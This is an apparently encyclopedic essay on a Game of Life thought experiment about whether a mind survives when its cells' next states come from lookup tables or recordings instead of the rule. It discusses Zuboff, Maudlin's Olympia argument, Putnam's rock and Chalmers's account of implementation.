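# Looked-up and computed cells: a Game of Life thought experiment about substrate independence and conscious experience

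## The thought experiment and the ideas it rests on

The puzzle of looked-up and computed cells is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A mind runs on a board of lights. Each light is on or off, and at every clock tick a simple rule determines which lights will be on next from which are on now. The pattern reproduces everything that goes on in someone's head while she smells coffee, and we assume that she really does experience the smell. Then an engineer changes the machinery so that, for some or all of the lights, a device looks up the next state in a table or a recording of an earlier run instead of computing it from the rule. Every state it looks up is the one the rule would have given, so the lights change exactly as before. The question is whether she still experiences the smell.

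A system has experience, in the sense used here, if there is "something it is like" to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) give the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as standard examples. Philosophers were already worrying about recordings and lookup tables in the 1980s, and in 2001 Lee Corbin raised the same worry about a Game of Life board, using three cases of his own.

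*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a forum post, gives a clean version of the thought experiment. Its author imagines a mind and its surroundings inside a grid of cells, with no input or output, and compares a computer that calculates each frame with one that loads the same frames from disk. The author assumes that both take the same time per frame, so both computers' memories pass through the same states for the same lengths of time. The author tentatively thinks the replayed mind is conscious and can't see why calculating the frames would matter, but still finds the conclusion counterintuitive.

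### The rule of Life

The board comes from the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway invented and Martin Gardner introduced to the public in his *Scientific American* column in 1970. The game is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states and all update together, step by step, according to the states of nearby cells. In Life, a cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Gardner's readers applied these rules by hand, with counters on a checkerboard. They needed a second colour to mark newborn cells, because all births and deaths happen at once and a newborn cell must not count as a neighbour until the next step.

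A simple example starts with three live cells side by side in the middle of a board with five rows and five columns. The board's edges wrap around, so the first and last columns are adjacent, as are the top and bottom rows. The centre cell has two live neighbours and survives. The cells at the two ends have one each and die. The dead cells directly above and below the centre have three each and come to life. The row has become a column, and one step later, by the same reasoning, it is a row again. Conway called this pattern a blinker.

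A blinker is far simpler than a mind, but a theorem connects them by showing that Life can run any program. A suitable starting pattern will behave as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite list of instructions. In *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, Rendell (2014) traces the proof back to Conway in 1982. Conway stored a number as the distance between patterns, used small moving patterns to push a block of live cells along a diagonal and bring it back, and showed that the board could also hold the basic parts of a logic circuit. Paul Chapman built a machine on this plan in 2002. Rendell built a Turing machine directly, together with patterns that extend its tape at both ends faster than the machine can use it up. Life can also emulate any other two-dimensional cellular automaton, according to *Algorithmic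 Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018), so a puzzle about another two-dimensional automaton would also apply to Life.

Strictly speaking, universality needs an unlimited board. A finite board has only finitely many patterns, as *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) points out, so anything running on it must eventually repeat itself or stop changing. This hardly matters for the thought experiment. If a program can reproduce what a brain does over one morning, it needs only finite memory, which a large enough finite board can provide.

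Life can run any program, but that doesn't show that a program can reproduce a brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes a common mistake that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini named the Church–Turing fallacy. People start from the thesis that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure and conclude that the mind must be computational, without asking whether the brain's activity is such a procedure. According to the paper, the view that silicon could have a mind rests on three separate claims: the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle, simulating them is feasible on hardware that somebody could build, and the simulation preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on.

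The Life thought experiment assumes that the brain is computable. Anyone who thinks, with Roger Penrose, that consciousness draws on uncomputable physics will reject this premise. Feasibility doesn't matter, since an imaginary board can be as large and as slow as anyone likes. The harder question is whether the board preserves the brain's organisation. The thought experiment assumes that it does when the cells follow the rule, but this becomes doubtful once their states come from a table or a recording.

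### Material and computation

Two theses, which people often confuse, make it reasonable to suppose that a board of lights could smell coffee. Substrate independence is the thesis that experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough to have an experience.

Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, shows how easy it is to confuse the two. He quotes David Chalmers's formulation of substrate independence, on which consciousness depends only on a system's functional organisation and not on whether biology or silicon implements it. He then traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom, which seems to be its origin, and finds at least four different claims there. One is that silicon processors could in principle support consciousness as well as carbon-based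 neurons can. Another is that a system with the right computational structures and processes can have experiences. Saad observes that this second claim, taken literally, leaves open whether anything non-biological could have those structures and processes.

The computational thesis is also narrower than functionalism in general, which identifies a mental state by its role (what causes it, what it leads to, and how it interacts with other states). Chandaria and colleagues give the example of a heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether its walls are muscle, plastic or titanium. Computational functionalism adds that the roles that matter are computational. A functionalist can reject this addition and hold, for instance, that pain has to act on hormones and survival instincts, and that processing information about damage does not amount to the same role.

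Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, presents substrate independence as a consequence of the strong view that the mind just is a computation, since the same computation can run on neurons or on chips. That inference seems fair, but the converse does not follow, because someone can think the material irrelevant and still deny that computation suffices. Integrated information theory is the usual example of a theory that bases consciousness on something other than computation. It requires a particular physical causal structure that ordinary computers lack, as *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) notes. Campero and colleagues point out that a person may reject computational functionalism and still accept conscious digital machines, provided the hardware has the right architecture, or may accept computational functionalism and rule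 digital machines out because the computation has to be analog. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends an intermediate view, on which the material is irrelevant only as long as a certain structure intrinsic to the system survives a change of material.

In 1970 people ran Life with counters on a Go board, with pencil on graph paper, and on a PDP-7 computer, and the blinker oscillated on all of them. Moving from counters to a computer changes the material. The puzzle about the lights keeps the same lights but changes how one pattern leads to the next. A person who thinks the experience stops under playback therefore concedes nothing to those who say that only brains can think. She may accept every argument for substrate independence, such as the ones from replacing neurons one at a time, and still say that a recording has the wrong organisation. Whether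 she is right depends on what "organisation" includes.

One candidate for inclusion is counterfactual dependence, which means that a state would have been different if earlier states or inputs had been different. Campero and colleagues explain it with multiplication. A device that shows 9 after someone enters 3 and 3 has not necessarily multiplied, because a device stuck on 9 would show the same result. To multiply, it must also be true that the device would have shown the right product for other numbers. Most formal accounts of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it runs, include a condition like this, partly because without one almost any object would count as running almost any program. In an analogy that Campero and colleagues take from Colin Klein, a videotape of somebody's life goes through the same sequence of states as the life but computes nothing.

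This is awkward for computational functionalists because whether a system computes depends partly on things that never happen, while it is natural to suppose that what a person feels at noon depends only on what is happening in her at noon. Campero and colleagues report this objection without endorsing it, and they note that not everyone shares the intuition behind it. In integrated information theory, even inactive elements contribute to experience.

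### Four sources for a next state

The blinker is lying flat in the middle row, and the machine behind the lights can get the board's next state in at least four ways.

It can apply the rule by counting the live neighbours of each of the 25 cells and comparing each count with two and three. A cell whose next state it works out this way is a computed cell.

The machine can use a neighbourhood table. A cell and its eight neighbours make nine cells, each live or dead, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. For each pattern, the table holds a 1 if the cell will be live at the next step and a 0 if it will be dead. The rule puts a 1 in 140 entries and a 0 in the other 372. The machine reads the nine cells row by row as a binary number and fetches the entry with that number. For the dead cell just above the centre of the blinker, the number is 000000111, or 7, and entry 7 is a 1, so the cell comes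 to life. For the centre cell, it is 000111000, or 56, and entry 56 is a 1, so the cell stays alive. For the left end, it is 000011000, or 24, and entry 24 is a 0, so the cell dies.

With a whole-board table, the machine reads all 25 cells as a single number and fetches all 25 new cells at once. The flat blinker is number 14,336. Entry 14,336 contains 135,296, the upright blinker, and entry 135,296 contains 14,336. The table needs an entry for each of the 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible boards.

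Finally, playback does not use the board. The recording has two frames, one flat and one upright, and the machine alternates between them by the clock.

| Source of the next state | What the machine reads at each step | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | each cell and its eight neighbours | no stored states |
| Neighbourhood table | each cell and its eight neighbours | 512 entries of 1 bit, or 64 bytes |
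| Whole-board table | all 25 cells together | 33,554,432 entries of 25 bits, about 105 million bytes |
| Playback | the number of the step | 2 frames of 25 bits, or 50 bits |

The neighbourhood table stays at 64 bytes however big the board is, while a recording grows in proportion to the number of cells and the number of steps. The whole-board table doubles its number of entries with every added cell, and at six by six it takes some 309 billion bytes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a well-known table of a similar kind, which stores what a given person would say next for every possible history of a conversation of bounded length. Such a table is finite, so in principle it exists as a mathematical object, but it is far too large for the observable universe. A whole-board table for a mind would also be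 too large to build. It can still be used in a thought experiment, but its size is a reason to be careful with intuitions about it, since nobody has ever encountered anything similar. A block table is intermediate in size. It gives the next state of a patch of cells from the patch and its surroundings, and for a patch of two by two it needs 65,536 entries of four bits.

The neighbourhood table seems unlikely to put anybody's experience at risk, because using it is another way of applying the rule, much as a child who knows the times tables by heart still multiplies. The table gives the same answer as the rule for every pattern of nine cells, and the machine still has to visit each cell and read its neighbours to find that answer. The physical difference is that 64 bytes of memory replace a circuit that counts. Somebody who believes that consciousness depends on the finest detail of the physical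 process could object to this change, but would presumably have to object just as much to swapping one design of counting circuit for another. Tables are also used inside machines that plainly compute. Rendell's Turing machine, for example, stores its program in a lookup table of nine memory cells, one for each combination of three states and three symbols.

So we learn very little about a cell from being told that its next state is "looked up". We also need to know which storage the state came from and what the machine had to read to find the right entry.

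### Deleting a cell

Interfering with the blinker shows this. If someone switches off its right-hand cell between two steps, while it is horizontal, two live cells remain. Gardner remarked that any pair of counters vanishes on the first move, wherever it is placed. This happens because neither live cell can have more than one live neighbour, and no dead cell can have three.

Under the rule, the next board is empty. The neighbourhood table gives the same result using different entries. The nine cells around the centre are now 000110000, or 48, and those around the dead cell above it are 000000110, or 6. Both entries are 0. In the whole-board table, the damaged board is number 12,288, whose entry is 0, the empty board. Under playback, the upright blinker appears on schedule, followed a step later by the flat one with the deleted cell back in place.

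The next board therefore depends on the present one in three of the cases, but not under playback. Playback still involves other counterfactual dependence, because the lights would have been different if the recording had been different, and the recording would have been different if the original run had gone another way.

The distinction between the full tables, which seem to belong with the rule, and the recording is less sharp than it looks. Over an undisturbed blinker's two phases, the machine reads only 27 of the 512 entries in the neighbourhood table and 2 of the 33,554,432 in the whole-board table. If the engineer erases all the others, an undisturbed run goes on as before. In the run where a live cell is deleted, the stripped neighbourhood table still yields an empty board, because the two remaining cells produce only neighbourhoods that the complete blinker had already produced somewhere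 on the board. It would lack a needed entry if a live cell were instead added above the centre. The stripped whole-board table has no entry for the two-cell board, so the machine stops. That table now holds only the same two frames as the recording, and the one remaining difference is that the machine checks the present board before it shows the next frame.

The engineer also doesn't have to treat all the cells alike. Suppose only the centre cell comes from the recording, where it is live in both frames, and the rule computes the other 24. The blinker blinks as usual. If the engineer deletes its right-hand end, every computed cell is dead at the next step, and the centre stays live on an otherwise empty board for as long as the recording loops. On a board with a mind on it, the engineer could convert the cells to playback one by one, and the sequence of patterns on the board would stay the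 same throughout.

In the original story nobody deletes a cell, so the four machines show the same lights in the same order, and a person could watch the board for years without being able to tell which one was running. The machines differ in what happens behind the board, since one counts neighbours and another fetches frames, and in what would have happened if a cell had gone missing. We can replace the blinker with the mind that smells coffee, and assume that it smells the coffee as long as the rule drives the lights. Does it still smell the coffee when the neighbourhood table, the whole-board table or the recording drives them instead? If the smell stops with one of these, which of the differences stopped it?

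## Recordings and idle machinery, from Zuboff to Maudlin (1981–1989)

Philosophers posed the puzzle with brains and Turing machines before anyone posed it with the Game of Life. Arnold Zuboff imagined taking a brain apart and feeding each piece the signals it would have received from the others. Tim Maudlin later designed a machine that does little more than replay a computation, with idle machinery attached that would take over if anything went differently.

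### A brain in more and more pieces

Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) is about a rich young man whose body is rotting, except for his nervous system. His scientist friends move his brain into a nutrient bath and attach a machine that can produce any pattern of firing in its neurons. They produce the pattern that looking through a hole in a frozen pond would have caused, and assume that he experiences the pond. They rely on what they call the neural theory of experience, which holds that the state of the nervous system, above all the pattern of activity in the relevant areas, determines whether an experience exists and what it is like. Some of them think the activity causes the experience and others think it is the experience, but this makes no difference to the project.

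One night a drunken watchman plunges his arm into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Rather than wait two months for it to heal, the friends want to run tiny wires from each severed neuron to its old partner in the other half. Then somebody points out that signals would take slightly longer over the wires and upset the timing. Radio has the same problem. One of the friends, Bert, proposes attaching an "impulse cartridge" to the cut surface of each hemisphere. This device will follow a program prepared in advance to deliver the impulses that would have come from the other half. Because no signal has to cross the gap, the timing is perfect, and the two halves can be kept in laboratories on opposite sides of town. Soon the friends see no reason to run both halves on the same day.

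Ten centuries later the brain is spread across billions of baths. Each bath holds one neuron, and a proud volunteer looks after the neuron's cartridge. The neurons fire in the right order again, as a few doubters had urged, but the volunteers merely assume that the order matters.

A man named Cassander grants that the brain can do without a body and a pond, but objects that its two halves may have to be close together. When the cartridges are introduced, he asks whether one half must actually cause what happens in the other. His colleagues always answer that the change can't register anywhere in the brain. Each neuron receives the impulses it would have received anyway, so no thought could differ, and if they attached a mouth, it would report the same enjoyment. This answer seems equally good whether the brain is in two pieces or a billion.

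Two men, both called Spoilar, bring the project down. One of them has replaced a worn neuron with a fresh one of the same type, as everybody does. A neighbour whose bath has broken expects to miss an experience due in five minutes, and asks to look after Spoilar's neuron for another later that day. Spoilar realises that his neuron is the same type as the neighbour's, so they could carry it over and fire it for the earlier experience too. Then he sees that they needn't move it, since location doesn't matter. One neuron could stand in for every neuron of its type in every experience. If timing doesn't matter either, it need only fire once. A single firing of each type of neuron would then provide for all possible experiences, and such firings already happen in ordinary heads. After vandals damage the baths, the other Spoilar looks at the operators bent over them and notices that their heads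 already contain all the activity that the next scheduled experience requires.

Both men see that the problem also applies to their own beliefs. If so little is enough for any experience, nobody's experience is evidence that he has a whole brain, and the physiology that led people to the neural theory loses its support. Zuboff is therefore arguing against the principle that an experience depends only on the pattern of neural activity, however that activity comes about. He says that physiology reduces to absurdity unless Cassander is right to some extent, but he doesn't say which of Cassander's conditions to restore.

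The steps in the story look alike to the scientists, but once cartridges replace the wires, a change in one hemisphere would no longer make a difference to the other. To see the same loss in a blinker, suppose each of the 25 cells has its own circuit, which applies the rule to the cell's present state but takes the states of its eight neighbours from a recording. Each cell then depends on its own past but not on the other cells. An undisturbed blinker blinks as usual. If the centre cell is turned off, the ordinary rule would give an empty board, but the recording still supplies the four cells around the centre with a live neighbour, so they keep switching on and off. The centre stays off because it has only two live neighbours at every step.

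Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that in an intact brain it can be true that neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not, but that this is false in Zuboff's brain once a cartridge drives B. The scattered neurons therefore no longer run the brain's program, and a computational functionalist can say that the experience ended when the cartridges went in. Maudlin even suggests that Zuboff's story might support the computational view, because it shows the need for something stronger than a pattern of firing. His own machine is meant to show that computation isn't strong enough either.

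### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin wants to show that the computational view is inconsistent with something nearly everyone believes, not to ask whether odd materials can have experiences. He can't see how pulses of water in pipes could give rise to a toothache, but he can't see how impulses along neurons do either, so he gives no weight to the feeling that old beer cans could never be conscious. A computer that takes one step every thousand years and lies in pieces in between also strikes him as very odd, but he admits he can't turn that into an objection.

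That further belief concerns timing. Toothaches happen at particular times, and it seems natural that what a person feels at 12:05 depends on what her brain is doing at 12:05. Maudlin turns this into a principle of supervenience on physical activity, on which two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, over that period. As evidence, he points out that stimulating particular areas of the brain produces pains and visual experiences at that moment, and that kinds of mental activity go with kinds of brain activity on an electroencephalograph. For his argument he needs only the modest consequence that an inert object that doesn't interact with a system can neither create nor end an experience in it.

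The computation in question is a Turing machine's. Its machine table lists what to write, where to move, and which state to enter for each combination of internal state and tape symbol. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape produces a toothache. Maudlin imagines a clockwork machine, Klara, that runs this program on that tape and may need to be as large as the solar system. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. The machine reads a trough by lowering a float into it and writes by filling or draining it. Klara computes in the ordinary way, with the water level determining what the gears do next.

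Maudlin then looks for the machine that could run the same program on the same tape with the least physical activity. He rules out trivial solutions, such as counting a rock's sitting on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 and its sitting there from 12:01 to 12:02 as two states of a computer.

He begins by placing the troughs side by side in the order Klara visits them, which is fixed for a given tape. Where Klara would return to a trough, he puts a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they share one water level. Klara's reading head now travels from left to right.

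An arm that travels along the row can take over this work. The arm strikes a rod to open the drain of each trough that Klara would have drained, and a hose on the arm fills each trough that Klara would have filled. At the other troughs, a barrier diverts the water. The arm makes every change that Klara would have made, in the same order. It also passes through enough distinct states, since each position above a trough is a different physical state.

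But the arm would make the same motions whatever was in the troughs, so at most it computes a constant function, one that gives the same output for every input. Maudlin thinks a computational functionalist has to deny that this produces a toothache. If such a trivial computation were enough, there would be little point in explaining the mind by computation.

So Maudlin adds a float at each trough, set beforehand to the level the water will have when the arm arrives, and a latch that holds the float until the arm passes. A chain connects each float to a block of wood that jams the gears of a complete copy of Klara, holding it in the state Klara would have reached at that step. If the water is at an unexpected level, the float moves, the chain pulls the block away, and the copy starts to run. Another chain then stops the arm. One extra copy stands at the end of the row, ready to continue when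 the arm has finished. Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia.

Maudlin defines Olympia as being in a given state of the program if an unblocked copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough where Klara would have been in that state. Under this definition, Olympia conforms to the machine table for every possible tape. If someone changes one trough beforehand, a copy takes over at the point where the arm would have gone wrong. On the expected tape, though, the floats stay put and none of the copies moves.

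### Where the premises conflict

The argument uses three premises.

1. Experience depends on the computation. Any system that runs the toothache program on the toothache tape has the toothache, and a system that performs no nontrivial computation has no experience.
2. Computation requires counterfactual dependence. To run a program, a system must go through the right states and must also be such that it would have followed the machine table on other tapes. Nothing more is needed.
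3. Experience supervenes on physical activity. Two systems with the same activity over a period have the same experience over that period.

Maudlin divides the first premise into a sufficiency condition and a necessity condition, and treats the necessity condition as part of what it means to run a program. He calls sufficiency, necessity and supervenience jointly inconsistent.

The contradiction comes from comparing two runs on the expected tape, one with the copies of Klara connected and one without them. In the connected run, Olympia would have handled any other tape correctly, so by premise 2 it runs the program, and by premise 1 it has a toothache. In the disconnected run, only the arm could do anything, and its motions don't depend on the troughs. By premise 2 it doesn't run the program or anything else of interest, so by premise 1 it has no toothache. Yet the same things happen in both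 runs. The arm moves, water flows, latches open, and the floats stay where they are. By premise 3 the two runs can't differ in experience, but premises 1 and 2 imply that they do.

Because readers may suspect that disconnecting a solar system's worth of clockwork must change something physical in the run, Maudlin describes two much smaller changes. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of every blocked copy, without touching them. If a chain ever pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia could no longer cope with other tapes. In the second, the chains slowly rust over many runs, until they would snap if anything pulled on them. Nothing else in the run changes when the chains become too weak, but according to premises 1 and 2 the toothache stops at that moment.

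Maudlin rejects the objection that a difference in what would have happened is already a difference in physical activity. He gives the example of a pinball game. If somebody removes pins that the ball never goes near, the ball follows the same path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way. Removing the pins might have changed where the ball ended up only if it had been pushed differently. He adds that if we may count anything convenient as a difference in activity, a dualist can also accept premise 3, by declaring every change in the soul a change in physical activity.

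The argument doesn't need the plumbing, and *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, an online post, restates it without the troughs. The post also notes that Bruno Marchal independently discovered his movie-graph argument in 1988. On the Life board, Olympia is a recording with a standby machine. The engineer records the morning with the coffee and lets the recording drive the lights. The standby machine can apply the rule but isn't running. Each light has a switch that moves only if the light fails to match the current frame. The switch then starts the standby machine, which disconnects the recording and continues by the rule from whatever is on the board. Maudlin needed a copy of Klara for every step, but one standby machine is enough here because a Life board has no state apart from its cells. Deleting the right-hand cell of a flat blinker now leads to an empty board, just as it does when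 the rule drives the lights. If the engineer has secretly cut the standby machine's power cable, the upright blinker appears instead. On a morning when nobody touches the lights, the cable affects nothing that happens, yet premises 1 and 2 imply that the smell of coffee depends on it.

This board passes the deletion test that distinguished playback from the rule. Any change to the lights has the same effect as it would on a computed board, although no light influences the next frame when the board is left undisturbed.

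### What Maudlin gives up

Maudlin keeps the second and third premises but gives up half of the first, concluding that running a program is not sufficient for experience. He says it may still be necessary, provided that the physical activity itself supports the program's counterfactual structure. In Olympia, that structure depends on parts that do nothing. He has no objection to a brain made of silicon, or of tanks and pipes, as long as its parts act on one another. His argument is therefore directed at computational functionalism and does not challenge substrate independence. He also thinks it favours functionalists who care about causal structure, since the jammed copies of Klara don't causally affect what Olympia does on the expected tape.

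Others have given up the third premise instead. *Re: Implementation*, a post from an online debate about Olympia, accepts that an inactive block can determine whether an experience occurs, because the block changes which program is running. Another post under the same title argues that supervenience on activity is probably true of human brains but false of Olympia, because of the contrivances Maudlin needed to build the machine. This argument has some force, since Maudlin's evidence comes entirely from brains, where the parts that support the counterfactuals are mostly the active ones.

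Maudlin answers by taking the argument back to the brain. Suppose a perfected electroencephalograph records every neuron on two occasions and the recordings match exactly, but between them somebody cut a connection that played no part on either occasion. Anyone who rejects premise 3 has to allow that the patient may have been conscious the first time and not the second. A computational functionalist could reply that a brain with one connection missing still runs a program similar enough to the old one to produce the same experience. That reply seems fair for the brain, but it doesn't help with the pieces of metal, because they disable all the copies of Klara together.

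A third option, which Valerie Gray Hardcastle takes in *Conscious Computations* (1993), is to drop the other half of premise 1 and say that the arm alone has the toothache. She describes a machine of tanks that multiplies numbers, with the water level in a tank standing for a number and an empty tank for zero. If every multiplication it receives includes a zero, the hose apparatus only ever knocks out stoppers, and all the parts needed for other multiplications sit idle. She says Maudlin's reasoning would make a computational theory of multiplication impossible, which is absurd. She concludes that a particular computation supervenes on present activity, while running a program also depends on what would happen with other inputs. A particular experience depends on the particular computation, and only being a conscious system requires the whole program, so the arm can have a toothache without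 being a conscious system. She accepts that the same would be true of leaves in her backyard if the wind happened to blow them into a configuration that mimicked her brain on waking.

This is consistent, but it means that the bare recording smells the coffee. Hardcastle also ties an experience to having the right pair of input and output, which Maudlin had rejected at the start because how a brain gets from input to output matters too. Her comparison with multiplication is less damaging than it looks. Few people would mind if idle parts helped to decide whether a device was multiplying, since nobody expects multiplication to be felt at a particular moment. Maudlin allows that intelligence and understanding seem more like dispositions than toothaches do, but he finds it implausible that Olympia could make the same movements and solve a problem intelligently with the extra metal out of the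 way but stupidly with it in place.

### Does Olympia run the program?

Two replies question premise 2. Eric Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that the input to a genuine computation must be an active cause of the computing, and that Olympia fails this condition. This looks right about Maudlin's machine. In Klara, the water level determines which course the gears take. On the expected tape, the level doesn't determine how Olympia's arm moves, and would have mattered only if it had been different. So Olympia doesn't run the program on that tape, with or without the jammed copies, and the two runs need not differ in experience.

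Maudlin could, however, rebuild the machine so that the arm stops at each trough until the float comes to rest at the expected level and trips a catch that releases the arm. The water level is then an active cause of every step. The copies of Klara remain idle on the expected tape, but the machine still needs them to handle any other. Barnes could answer that this is the wrong kind of causation, because the level only permits a move fixed in advance, whereas in a real computation it determines which of several moves occurs. But the alternative moves are, again, events that never happen. To exclude the rebuilt machine, Barnes's condition needs an account of what makes an input an actual cause of a step, which later work on actual causation tries to provide.

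Barnes's and Maudlin's views are closer than their conclusions suggest. Maudlin also concludes by requiring counterfactual relations that depend on the system's activity. He treats this as a requirement beyond computation, while Barnes counts active causation by the input as part of computation itself.

In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Colin Klein (2008) describes the problem that consciousness supervenes on activity and computation supervenes on structure, so it seems that conscious states can't supervene on computational ones. He responds with a dispositional theory of implementation, in which computing activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing the computing. Structure that plays no part in the activity isn't required, so a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of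 them. The blinker's stripped neighbourhood table is a simple example, since it gives the right answers for the blinker but has none for many other boards.

This weakens Maudlin's original argument considerably. If a program doesn't have to be able to run on every input, the jammed copies of Klara don't matter, and neither do the rust and the pieces of metal. We could even remove all of Klara's gears that stay still on the toothache tape, and the rest would still compute the toothache.

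The bare arm is the harder case for Klein. If it counts as running the program on one tape, playback would seem to count too, and Maudlin's complaint about trivial computations applies again. The better answer is probably that the arm doesn't count, because it ignores the water levels even on the tape Maudlin built it for, while a Klara without its unused gears still responds to each level it meets. On this reading, Klein and Barnes agree about Olympia, and the stripped table is still classed with the computed board.

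Klein's proposal loosens a condition that also blocks the claim, associated with Hilary Putnam, that almost any complex object runs almost any program. In a later handbook chapter, *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Klein points out that Maudlin doesn't need this claim and presupposes that suitable counterfactual conditions rule it out. If a system has to respond correctly only to the inputs it actually receives, much of the protection against the claim is lost, and the theory of dispositions has to supply it instead.

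## What it takes to run a computation (1988–2002)

Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table giving the state that follows each one. The philosopher Oron Shagrir points out that a human being and a rock would then have the same functional organisation. Anyone who thinks the right computation is enough for experience would have to attribute experience to rocks or give up the view, as Putnam did.

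If he was right, playback runs the same computation as the rule, but only because everything does.

### A blinker in a rock

Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, as an undisturbed blinker does. Suppose a recording of the blinker has seven frames, starting and ending with the flat one. To find this run in a rock, we watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s1 be the set of physical states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. We define "flat" as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "upright" as being in s2, s4 or s6. The rock is then flat and upright in alternate minutes, matching the recording. The morning with the coffee would need many more definitions, but they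 would be no harder to write.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam has shown too little about the transitions between states. Putnam shows only that upright came after flat each time flat occurred between 12:00 and 12:07. Implementation requires what Chalmers calls a strong conditional, meaning that if the system were in the flat state, however it got there, it would go on to the upright one. Chalmers doesn't rely on the obvious objection that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" isn't a genuine state of the rock, because there seems to be no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection.

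The rock doesn't satisfy this requirement, because a kick at 12:03 could have put it into a state that isn't on the list, so even the transitions that occurred were not reliable. The mapping also covers only the two board states that the blinker reaches and leaves out all the others. Chalmers therefore requires a mapping from the system's physical states onto all the states of the automaton. For every transition in the automaton's table, being in a physical state that maps to the earlier state must cause the system to enter one that maps to the later state.

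States that never occur are included because a single run doesn't determine which automaton is running. Suppose we change Life's rule so that a live cell survives only with two live neighbours, not three. A blinker behaves exactly as before, because none of its live cells ever has three, so we can't tell from its run alone which rule produced it. But a square of four live cells, which lasts for ever in Life, vanishes at once under the new rule. Chalmers describes Putnam's rock as reproducing only a trace of the automaton, meaning the automaton's states in a single run.

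### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that strong conditionals don't exclude very much by themselves. He adds to the rock a clock that steps reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial that stays where it is set. With the dial at 1, we match the clock's ticks with the undisturbed blinker. With the dial at 2, we match them with the run that starts from a flat blinker without its right-hand cell, so the first tick stands for a board with two live cells and all later ticks for the empty board. If the dial has enough settings, every possible board turns up in some run and leads reliably to its proper successor, so the rock implements the whole board as a finite-state automaton.

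A playback machine with a large library of recordings and a knob for choosing between them would do just as well.

Chalmers concludes that an automaton without input is unsuitable for describing a mind. Its states form sequences that never branch, and a system with a clock and a dial can imitate these. Adding input allows a state to have several successors, but he finds that such automata can be imitated too. A system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every finite-state automaton whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way. In his example, a device that outputs zero for every input would, with a dial and such a record, also implement a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result.

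In 1981, Ned Block described a giant lookup table that lists an output for every series of inputs. Chalmers thinks such a table may implement every finite-state automaton with the right behaviour, depending on how we treat the end of a finite table. He finds it troubling that even an infinite lookup table would then be as conscious as a person.

### One component for each cell

Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of component states. The small Life board has 25 components, each live or dead. To implement it, a physical system must divide into 25 parts in distinct regions, and the states of each part must map to the states of the corresponding cell. For every transition rule, if the system is in a physical state that maps to the old list and receives the corresponding input, if any, this must cause it to enter a state that maps to the new list. Where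 a component's next state depends on only a few components, as in a cellular automaton, Chalmers allows the causal condition to mention only those few.

For the small board, this gives 512 conditionals per cell, one for each pattern of the cell and its neighbours, or 12,800 in total. An undisturbed blinker triggers 46 of them, but all of them have to be true.

The rock with a clock and a dial no longer qualifies, because it has no region for the centre cell that could change while the regions for the other 24 cells stayed the same. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) considers an automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values. To implement it, an object must satisfy at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ constraints, each of which requires one particular result out of at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He calculates that the chance of an arbitrary object satisfying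 them all is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The new automaton can be interesting without input. Chalmers mentions a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, whose neurons still depend on one another in countless ways. The mind on the Life board is in a similar position, because the board contains her surroundings and receives no input from outside.

### Testing the four sources

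A board that applies the rule and a board that uses the neighbourhood table both satisfy all 12,800 conditionals. Chalmers lists changes that preserve a system's "causal topology", his term for the pattern of interaction among its parts. They include replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, and replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. Replacing a counting circuit with a small table is the same kind of change.

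Playback fails even for the transitions it displays. If someone resets the lights to the flat blinker just before the flat frame is due, flat is followed by flat. So when the lights do change from flat to upright, the cause is the step number and not the flat pattern.

A board on which only the centre cell comes from the recording is harder to assess. The other 24 cells satisfy all their conditionals, but the centre cell is always live, which is wrong for 372 of its 512 patterns. By Chalmers's definition, one false conditional means the system doesn't implement the automaton, so this board doesn't run Life. It does run a very similar automaton in which the centre cell never dies. If the engineer converts one cell of the coffee board to playback, the original computation ends immediately, but the smell might continue. Whether it does depends on which similar automata are also enough for the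 experience, and a definition of implementation can't determine that.
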